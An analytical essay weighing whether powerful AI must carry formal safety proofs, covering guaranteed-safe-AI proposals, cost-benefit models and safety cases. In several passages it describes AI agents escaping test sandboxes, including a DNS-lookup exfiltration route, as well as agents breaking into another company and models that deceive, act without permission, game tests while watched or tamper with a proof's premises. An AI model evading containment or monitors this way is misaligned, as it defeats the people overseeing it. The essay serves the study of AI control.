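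This method works because later patients resemble the ones in the trial, and because a drug works the same way in a trial as outside it. An AI system's users may search for inputs that cause harm, and a capable system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A regulator would therefore need a different kind of bound, such as the upper limit on the probability of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues want to derive from a world model. Nobody has derived one for a general-purpose system, so for now Tegmark's law would ban AGI. That may still be a good law, but the case for it would depend on how dangerous AGI is.

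### Yudkowsky on long proofs

Yudkowsky preferred proofs to careful reading because, as he commented in 2005, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. Suppose each step of an argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error that human readers miss. An argument with ten steps then has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing such an error, but one with 10,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance. A machine checks every step against the same few rules. If the rules and the checker are sound, every step of a proof that passes is correct.

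His example was processor design. No known algorithm could prove a design correct on its own within the age of the universe, but engineers can choose useful intermediate results and have a machine check the reasoning that connects them. He hoped an AI system could do the same when it rewrote its own code.

Yudkowsky is right about steps, but some risks increase as a proof grows. A longer proof about a real machine often covers more parts, and each sensor or motor adds an assumption. If a proof depends on 50 assumptions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they are all true is about 60 per cent.

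Yudkowsky's point also doesn't show that proof is necessary. Small risks add up over a long series of rewrites, but a proof is only one way to prevent that. If the first rewrite carried a risk of 1 in 1,000 and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total would stay below 1 in 500 however long the series was. Nobody knows how to make the risks shrink like that without proofs, so he had good reason to want them.

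### The slogan that an unproved system will fail

MIRI's 2013 post on the limits of proof contains the much stronger claim that a Friendly AI might work if researchers prove it correct, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

Taken literally, this is false, because a program behaves the same way whether or not anyone has proved anything about it. MIRI presumably means that nobody will arrive at a correct design without understanding it well enough to prove it correct. But MIRI gives no argument for "definitely" in the post, and its other claims there are more modest. It presents proofs as a source of extra confidence, and suggests in a footnote that designers might make only the top control layer of an early AGI suitable for proof.

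Cryptography provides a counterexample. The US government adopted the AES cipher in 2001, and it now protects much of the world's internet traffic. Nobody has proved it secure, but after 25 years of public attempts nobody has found a practical attack on the full cipher. MIRI could reply that cryptographers knew what would count as breaking AES, while friendliness is much harder to define and to test. That is true, but a missing definition is just as much of an obstacle to a proof.

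### Flaws that exist and flaws that somebody can find

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is wrong in general, because some safe systems have no proof of their safety. Even where a violation is possible, a clever attacker may never find it.

Suppose a lock opens only for a secret key of 128 random binary digits. Nobody can prove that an outsider will never open it, because a lucky guess would work. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so an attacker who tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If guessing is the only way in, engineers can still prove that *N* guesses succeed with a probability of at most *N*/2¹²⁸, however intelligent the attacker is.

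Most flaws in real software are far easier to find than this key. In 2026, AI agents left test environments that developers had built to contain them, so concern about hidden flaws is no longer limited to a hypothetical superintelligence.

Verified software could prevent such an escape if the agent relied on a coding mistake in the software that confines it, because a proof like the one for the seL4 microkernel could rule out that mistake. But if somebody set the network rules to let the agent reach an outside machine, verified software would enforce those rules exactly, and the agent would still get out.

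Engineers could also prove that the rules leave no route to the internet, provided they know every possible route. If the rules block web pages but allow name lookups, the requests that convert a website's name into a numerical address, the agent could send a message by looking up names that spell it out. Engineers who considered only web pages in their proof would miss this route.

### Evidence that an adversary can fake

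Tegmark and Omohundro's best argument for proof is that a hostile system can fake other kinds of evidence. It can pass a test by behaving well while people are watching, or persuade an inspector that it is harmless. But it can't construct a valid proof of a false theorem, however clever it is. They distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one where people can be confident that it is safe, and they think only proofs can provide that confidence against a hostile system.

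A proof is much harder to fake than a test result, but the adversary can still interfere with the proof's premises. For example, it could tamper with the measurements used to calculate a vehicle's braking rate, or suggest a specification with a gap that it plans to exploit later.

The premise also sets a standard that no physical machine can meet, because a proof covers only a mathematical model of the machine. If other approaches must guarantee success, so must Tegmark and Omohundro's, and none of them can. A more defensible claim is that proofs leave fewer flaws than other methods do. That is very likely true of a small gatekeeper with a clear specification, since the seL4 proof exposed many faults that testing had missed. Nobody has been able to make the comparison for a whole AI system.

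### Whether the models will be ready

Some researchers doubt that proofs about AGI will ever be possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This is a minor worry for most machines. Engineers didn't have to rebuild their bridges when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, because both theories predict almost the same behavior for bridges. Goertzel also doubts that anyone could prove that a real AGI would stay close to its original goal, which is a much more serious problem for proofs of alignment.

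In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic about timing because of the progress of automated provers. AI had proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in the Metamath library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Large AI-written proofs have since confirmed this part of their forecast.

Andrew Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he expects the main delay to come earlier, in modelling the world and writing the specification. In 2022 the leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple one, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Experts have already spent millions of hours on problems like these. Dickson assumes that an AGI would only match a human expert, and he doubts that even a huge number of AGIs would make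 a breakthrough soon. If the work needs superintelligence, he argues, AI will become dangerous before it can help enough.

Dickson probably underestimates what so much extra labour could do. A million expert-level AI systems could match ten million hours of researchers' work in ten hours. They would still have to wait for experiments, because extra labour doesn't make cells grow faster. His argument is therefore more convincing for biology than for software, which a computer can often test in seconds.

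Omohundro replies that safety engineers design systems and don't have to predict everything in nature. Chipmakers, for example, follow design rules that keep their circuits within the range where simple models work. He also thinks people would gain a lot by formally writing down today's safety rules and checking that systems follow them, which requires no new science.

Ammann expects AI to help with the models too (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). An assistant could suggest parts of a model and look for consequences that would surprise the model's human author. It might point out, for example, that a model of a battery ignores heat from the charger. She would not let AI write the whole model, because a mistaken or scheming system could put errors into it. She also claims less than Tegmark and Omohundro, arguing only that the approach deserves serious investment alongside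 others.

These replies are convincing for machines that people design to be predictable, but less so for anything that depends on human bodies or minds. Recent results also support Dickson's distinction. AI has become very good at proofs, but Claude Opus 4.8 still wrote specifications that failed an audit almost half the time. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by Galois, a company that specialises in such work, describes verified systems as still rare, expensive and mostly isolated from one another.

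Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI system may need to reach the level of AGI before it can rewrite all its own knowledge as code. A ban on AGI that lacks a safety proof might then forbid the tool people need to produce the proof. They hope to avoid this by having a separate AI system study the network and extract what it has learned. Otherwise, people would have to run the unproved AGI in a sealed environment and trust that the environment would contain it.

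### The dispute of 1979

Computer scientists had a similar argument long before anyone proposed proofs for AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it in their own words and use the result elsewhere. Even then, mistakes can survive for years. The flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture went unnoticed for eleven years. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a proof about a program would be so long and tedious that nobody would read it, so people could only take it on faith.

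The article was popular with some practitioners. Pomerantz, a manager, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that he was grateful for its explanation of why he should not look for proofs that his company's programs were correct. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who rebutted the article in his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), later complained that it had compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted. Omohundro thinks the article set computer science back by decades.

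For a long time, the labor required was enough to keep verification rare. When the seL4 proof was announced, Schneier on Security's *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness* put the rate at 250 lines of code per person-year and warned against expecting the method to be practical soon.

The same proof is evidence against the reason De Millo and colleagues gave. It is far too long to win trust through the kind of reading they described, yet DARPA's researchers moved a helicopter's critical functions onto the kernel. They could trust the proof because a machine had checked it and people could examine the specification. The social process still matters, but people now apply it to the specification and the checker.

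De Millo and colleagues also objected that real programs have complicated specifications and keep changing. This objection has held up better. AI now makes it much easier to update a proof when the code changes, but people still have to decide whether the new specification describes what they want.

### Whether verified systems can compete

Even if proofs arrive in time, companies may prefer to do without them. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that replacing general AI with verified software would be uncompetitive, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks.

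Tegmark and Omohundro reply that neural networks are better at learning, but that once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. In a small demonstration included in Tegmark's talk, he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into Python code, and proved in the language Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data.

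This demonstrates the whole process, but on a task that already had a precise specification and a short, well-known algorithm. If a network learned to recognise tumours in scans, nobody could write a comparable theorem for the extracted code to satisfy. Tegmark expects most of a large language model's parameters to store facts, so that only a small part would need a proof. But a verified algorithm can still recommend a fatal dose if the information it looks up about a drug is wrong.

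Another proposal is to build AI only as a tool, which answers questions but takes no actions. Hatfield-Dodds calls this unstable. As soon as a company releases such a tool, somebody will ask it for the best action, expressed as commands for a robot. A few lines of code can then carry out the commands, report the results to the tool and ask again. The tool is now part of an agent, and a proof about its individual answers doesn't cover what the robot does.

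Omohundro replies that he wants to put a gatekeeper between powerful AI and the world, not to eliminate machine learning. If the gatekeeper controls the robot, it can check every command, and the loop makes no difference. But whoever writes the loop can choose a robot without a gatekeeper, so the requirement has to apply to dangerous devices as well as to AI companies. Omohundro also worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm, and rules for large data centres would not cover them.

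A law could make competition fairer by imposing the cost on every company it covers. Ammann adds that companies could reuse the same world model and specification for many AI systems, spreading the expense. Neither helps against competitors outside the law's reach, and even a modest loss of performance could give companies a strong reason to move outside it too.

### The requirement that survives

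The remaining premise, that provable properties cover the harms that matter, is plausible for some physical catastrophes but false for harms caused through persuasion or through unverified machines elsewhere on the internet. It therefore doesn't follow that powerful AI must always come with a proof of safety. No general-purpose system could meet that requirement for now, and even a system with a valid proof could cause harms that its specification leaves out.

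A narrower requirement, which doesn't involve proving anything about the AI system's goals, is much easier to defend. Anyone who lets an AI system control equipment that could kill many people should install a gatekeeper, with a machine-checked proof that the gatekeeper enforces written limits. They should also publish the assumptions behind the proof and provide separate evidence for them. The requirement applies where people can state the limits precisely and a safe fallback exists, as with a DNA synthesiser that can simply stop.

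The proved limit can be a probability, because the guaranteed safe approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, as Martinez Suñe reminds Dickson. Dickson considers a 1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen much less interesting than a guarantee, and a 1 per cent chance per order would indeed be disastrous for a machine that fills a million orders a year. If the chance were one in a trillion per order, the machine would be expected to fail about once in a million years.

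Tegmark and Omohundro's first priorities, nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, fit this narrower requirement well. They also show why the evidence for the assumptions matters. According to their paper, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. Verified software could have enforced the rule "no launch without the code" perfectly and still let through anyone who tried eight zeros.

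## The argument that a proof matters only for the risk it removes

A proof that a missile system's software meets its specification hardly makes the system safer if the launch code is 00000000. Cases like this support the view that a proof matters only for the risk it removes. People who hold this view want to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. Before pursuing a proof, they ask how much risk it would remove, how likely researchers are to finish it in time, and what the same researchers could achieve by doing something else.

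### High confidence without a proof

Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct" AI in 2008, but by 2022 he was asking for much less. He said he no longer cared what method anyone used, as long as there was good reason to believe that a powerful and useful AI system would not kill everyone. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in reaching "less than certainty of killing literally everyone".

One writer who follows him calls an AGI safe if running it carries at most a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. They expect that anyone who got the risk of a really useful AGI below 50 per cent could easily push it much lower, and compare this to improving a randomised program that is right 51 per cent of the time. If we run such a program 10,000 times and take the majority answer, we'll be right about 98 per cent of the time. The comparison is weak because a single bad outcome from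 an AGI kills everyone, so nobody can run it 10,000 times and keep the most common outcome.

Some people who want theorems also see them only as a means to an end. In an online discussion of why AI safety might need theorems, one participant said that high confidence from other sources could be enough. The participant would be comfortable switching on an AI system that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though nobody has proved the conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

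That confidence seems reasonable. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Larger even numbers also tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways, with hundreds of trillions of ways for a number near 10¹⁸, so a later exception would be very surprising. An adversary also can't make the conjecture false, though one could look for a wet road where a braking assumption fails.

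The post's author agreed that such theorems are useful if people trust the premise more than they already trust the system, and wanted them for practical reasons, since a theorem can apply to larger versions of a system, to conditions unlike those in training, and to an opponent searching for failures. A critic replied that something unexpected always happens, and that people who think they have only one attempt should find a way to get more.

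OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports the critic. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. This worked because people survived the failures, so a proof is worth more when the first serious failure is more likely to be fatal.

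### How much a perfect proof would help on Mars

According to Andrew Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk. If engineers could remove that share by proving all the software correct, the chance of failure would fall by a fifth, from 50 to 40 per cent.

Forty per cent is the best case, because some of the missions saved from a software fault would fail for another reason. The proofs would also need specifications that cover every way the software can ruin a mission. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program gave thruster figures in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. A proof would have exposed this error only if its specification had included the units.

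On a mission that costs $1 billion, cutting the chance of failure by ten percentage points is still worth $100 million on average, so a $20 million proof that did this would be a bargain. But if $20 million of extra parachute tests would cut the chance of failure by 15 points, the engineers should pay for those first.

Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proofs, came to a similar view of ordinary software in 1995. He had expected programmers to welcome formal methods as programs grew larger and more critical, but found that failures nearly always came from poor analysis of what the program should do, or from poor management. Proofs can probably remove a larger share of the risk now than they could then, because attackers, now including AI agents, deliberately search for coding faults.

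### A long shot and a safer bet

Suppose researchers can work on either a proof or monitoring. The proof has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and would then remove 90 per cent of the risk from AI. Monitoring has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and would then remove 25 per cent of the risk. On average, the proof removes 0.1 × 90 = 9 per cent of the risk and monitoring removes 0.6 × 25 = 15 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the proof lowers it by an average of 1.8 percentage points and monitoring by 3.

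These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The proof would be the better choice if its chance of success were above one in six, and nobody can estimate such chances precisely. Delay also reduces the proof's value. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years and the proof takes six, it can affect only the last 40 per cent of the risk, so the expected reduction in risk falls from 9 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

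The ranking can change if people pursue both projects. Suppose the projects succeed or fail independently, are ready at the same time, and each removes its share of whatever risk the other leaves. On average, 0.91 × 0.85, or about 77.4 per cent, of the risk remains, so together they remove about 22.6 per cent. Adding the proof to the monitoring therefore removes over 7 per cent of the original risk. If the monitoring team already has plenty of money, more might only raise its chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, which would remove 2.5 per cent. The next grant should then go to the proof, even though monitoring ranked higher in the original comparison.

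A proof adds most if it works where monitoring fails, and less if both depend on the same thing, such as companies' willingness to cooperate. Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* for an "anytime" portfolio, so that people always have the best methods available at the time. One commenter who works on Guaranteed Safe AI describes it as some of the layers in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each layer covers holes in the others, and admits that "guaranteed" is then the wrong word.

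### Why the last 1 per cent can matter

On a single occasion, cutting the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, the same as cutting it from 11 per cent to 10. The two cuts are no longer equal if the danger recurs every year. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent, and removing the risk raises it to 100 per cent. Cutting the annual risk from 11 per cent to 10 still leaves the chance of surviving a century below 1 in 30,000.

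So someone who cares only about risk has good reason to demand much more than a 50 per cent chance of survival once powerful AI is in constant use. This doesn't make a proof necessary, because an annual risk of 0.01 per cent gives a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century, however that risk is achieved. But observation alone could hardly establish such a low risk, since we would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident of it. We would have to rely on an argument about how the system works, and a proof could supply part of that argument.

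### Evidence that rivals can check

A proof can also reduce risk by changing what other people do. Suppose two rival companies both want to stop training at an agreed limit, but neither trusts the other. Each company values the outcome at 10 if both stop and 6 if both continue. A company that continues alone gets 8, and one that stops alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 10*p* on average and continuing is worth 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 2*p*. Stopping is better only if *p* is above 0.75. Evidence that raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.95 therefore gives the company a reason to stop, even though it doesn't change how either company's AI behaves.

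Ammann thinks formal methods can supply such evidence without requiring the companies to trust each other. For example, a company might prove that a computing cluster performed fewer than an agreed number of operations during a training run. It could use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else.

For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without revealing which one is red. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls looked identical, you would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers would convince your friend. By contrast, a company that relied on ordinary tests might have to show its rival a lot of sensitive data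 before the rival had good reason to believe the results.

The proof would still depend on the meter that counts the operations, and it wouldn't reveal a second cluster that the company had hidden. Proof also isn't enough if a company gains most by continuing alone. If continuing alone is worth 12 in the example instead of 8, a company does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so the companies would need penalties as well as proof.

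### Safer infrastructure and clearer concepts

Ammann also counts the benefits of replacing faulty software with verified software. In a comment under her post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be great, but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". He later added that it could be part of one. Others answered that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, and that a thief could use a stolen model to defeat the developer's safety plans. On the instrumental view, if verified software makes such theft less likely, that reduction in risk counts, whichever field the work belongs to.

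An attempt at a proof can be useful even if it fails. MIRI's staff have said they worked in mathematical logic mainly to build simple models that would help them understand the problem, because testing required knowledge of AGI that nobody had. Yudkowsky thought researchers learned more by finding out whether a proof worked than by arguing in words. The work on shutdown buttons supports this view, since writing the compensation scheme formally exposed incentives that are easy to miss in a verbal description.

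One critic was suspicious because MIRI seemed to have found a new reason to do the same research. Still, attempting proofs seems to improve understanding, though nobody has measured the gain. That is a reason to attempt them, but not to forbid a system just because it lacks a proof.

### What a proof can cost

A proof can make people careless. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance each year of a dangerous fault, and the operators catch 90 per cent of faults in time, so the annual risk of an accident is 0.1 per cent. A proof then eliminates half the faults, but the operators hear that the system is "verified" and catch only half of the rest. The risk rises to 0.25 per cent. Greg Anderson, who researches formal verification, calls this kind of overconfidence a classic problem in the field.

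People may also rely on an assumption they haven't noticed. For example, a training method might be meant to reduce an error *x*² by repeatedly moving *x* downhill. If *x* moved continuously, we could prove that it always approaches 0. But a computer moves *x* in steps. With a step size of 1.1, each step multiplies *x* by 1 − 2 × 1.1 = −1.2, so *x* goes from 1 to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, getting further from 0 each time.

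A participant in the discussion about theorems imagined a fatal version of this mistake, in which the jumps cause training to produce a different AI system from the one in the proof. The post's author replied that researchers should start with simple theorems and test each one against reality before building on it. Such testing would catch many of these errors, but it takes time.

Time spent on proofs can let a less careful rival get ahead. Another participant compared two blockchains, shared records used for digital money and contracts. Ethereum's developers moved quickly, and its users have lost hundreds of millions of dollars to attacks and security failures. People who had left Ethereum founded Cardano and designed it with formal verification in mind, but it has been much less successful. The participant pointed out that Ethereum's head start may explain the difference, so the comparison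 is only weak evidence that proofs held Cardano back, though it does show that better security doesn't always win customers.

A company that needs a proof has a reason to prove a weaker claim. Suppose a law bans care robots unless the manufacturer proves that they never press on a patient with more than 50 newtons of force. The manufacturer can't prove this for patients who fall against the robot, so it limits the theorem to patients who are lying still. It can then prove the theorem and call the robot verified, but the robot is as dangerous as before.

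Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many alignment researchers make a similar mistake by focusing on alignment, which he considers a subsidiary goal. The real aim is to make very powerful AI safe for humanity. He compares this to a swimmer with weak arms, who may need stronger ones to reach the Olympics but will eventually swim worse if she aims only for arm strength. He adds that alignment work has made AI more attractive as a product and so sped up its development. A proof could do the same if it persuaded a regulator to allow a system whose main dangers lay outside the specification.

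### One verified system among many

Even a perfectly aligned AI system would not stop other people from building dangerous ones. Nielsen expects armies and some open-source groups to want models without the usual restrictions. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. A proof about the original model would not cover a version retrained in this way.

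Suppose ten companies each run a system with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 per cent. A perfect proof for one company's system lowers this only to 16.6 per cent, while proofs for all ten would eliminate this risk. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how many companies adopt the proof. A gatekeeper on a DNA synthesiser has an advantage because it limits what every AI system can do with that machine, including unverified ones.

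### What developers and expert bodies have asked for

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the points of broad agreement from an April 2025 meeting in Singapore, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. The planning committee included Tegmark, Russell and Bengio, three of the best-known advocates of proofs. Among many other lines of research, the group recommended work on systems "guaranteed" to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. It noted that such guarantees could cover only some parts of a system.

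Song and colleagues describe formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions", but acknowledge that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. They favour defence in depth, using several layers of protection in case one fails. Their document covers technical research, not policy, so they don't ask governments to require proofs.

Song and colleagues expect verification and testing to contribute to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies took an interest in them.

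In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI later put its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

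A proof can be one piece of evidence in a safety case. For example, a developer might argue that a model in training is very unlikely to reach the internet unnoticed. Suppose the model tries in 1 run out of 100, an attempt gets through the barriers 1 time in 50, and the monitors miss 1 attempt in 10. If these events are independent, the risk is 1 in 50,000 per run. Allowing for doubts about its assumptions, a proof about the barriers might reduce their failure rate to 1 in 500, which would reduce the overall risk to 1 in 500,000 per run.

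Multiplying the layers' failure rates often understates the risk, because a model clever enough to get through the barriers may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the attempts that get through, the original risk is 1 in 10,000. The developer would need evidence about how the layers fail together, and a proof about one layer can't provide it.

By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the new requirements slow releases and that the company relies on several layers of protection because the July incident had shown the danger of trusting barriers alone. Frontier training resumed on 1 October, now without live internet access, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they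 had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A safety case therefore needs outsiders who try to prove it wrong.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Nobody knows how to turn these questions into theorems about a large network, so the assessors must rely on tests and records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the agreements but objects that the assessors get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

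Companies have also asked for rules that would bind their rivals. In September, Lehane called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later proposal that developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI had not yet said where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

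### The case for a standard that does not move

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leading AI companies have adopted safety policies to keep risks "at an acceptable level". But the level people accept can rise. Suppose a company accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe for its first release, and a risk one-fifth higher for each release after that. No single increase looks alarming, but after 20 of them the company is accepting a 3.8 per cent risk.

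NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, but managers came to accept it over the following years because the shuttles kept returning safely. In January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

The best reason to keep proof as a goal in its own right is that a proof is less vulnerable to pressure than a risk estimate. A manager under pressure can persuade colleagues to lower an estimate, but a proof checker will still reject an invalid proof. A rule against running a system without a proof is also harder to relax gradually than a limit on estimated risk.

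The pressure can shift to the specification, as it did with the care robot, or to the assumptions, which proof checkers don't test. The standard therefore stays fixed only if somebody outside the company sets both in advance and has to approve any change. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could do this only if it were independent of its founders. It could also set a numerical limit on risk, but people would still have to estimate whether a system met it.

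Companies sometimes resist pressure to release a model even when the safety standard is flexible. In September 2026, without any rule about proofs, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive and sometimes acted without permission.

People who hold the instrumental view can accept the argument for a fixed standard, because it is an argument about risk. If managers who judge each case separately tend to talk themselves into taking dangerous risks, a strict rule may save more lives than their judgement would, even though it sometimes blocks a safe system. Blocking a safe system does little harm in the case of a DNA synthesiser, where a refused order usually means only a delay, but much more in the case of general-purpose AI, where the blocked systems could have done a great deal of good.
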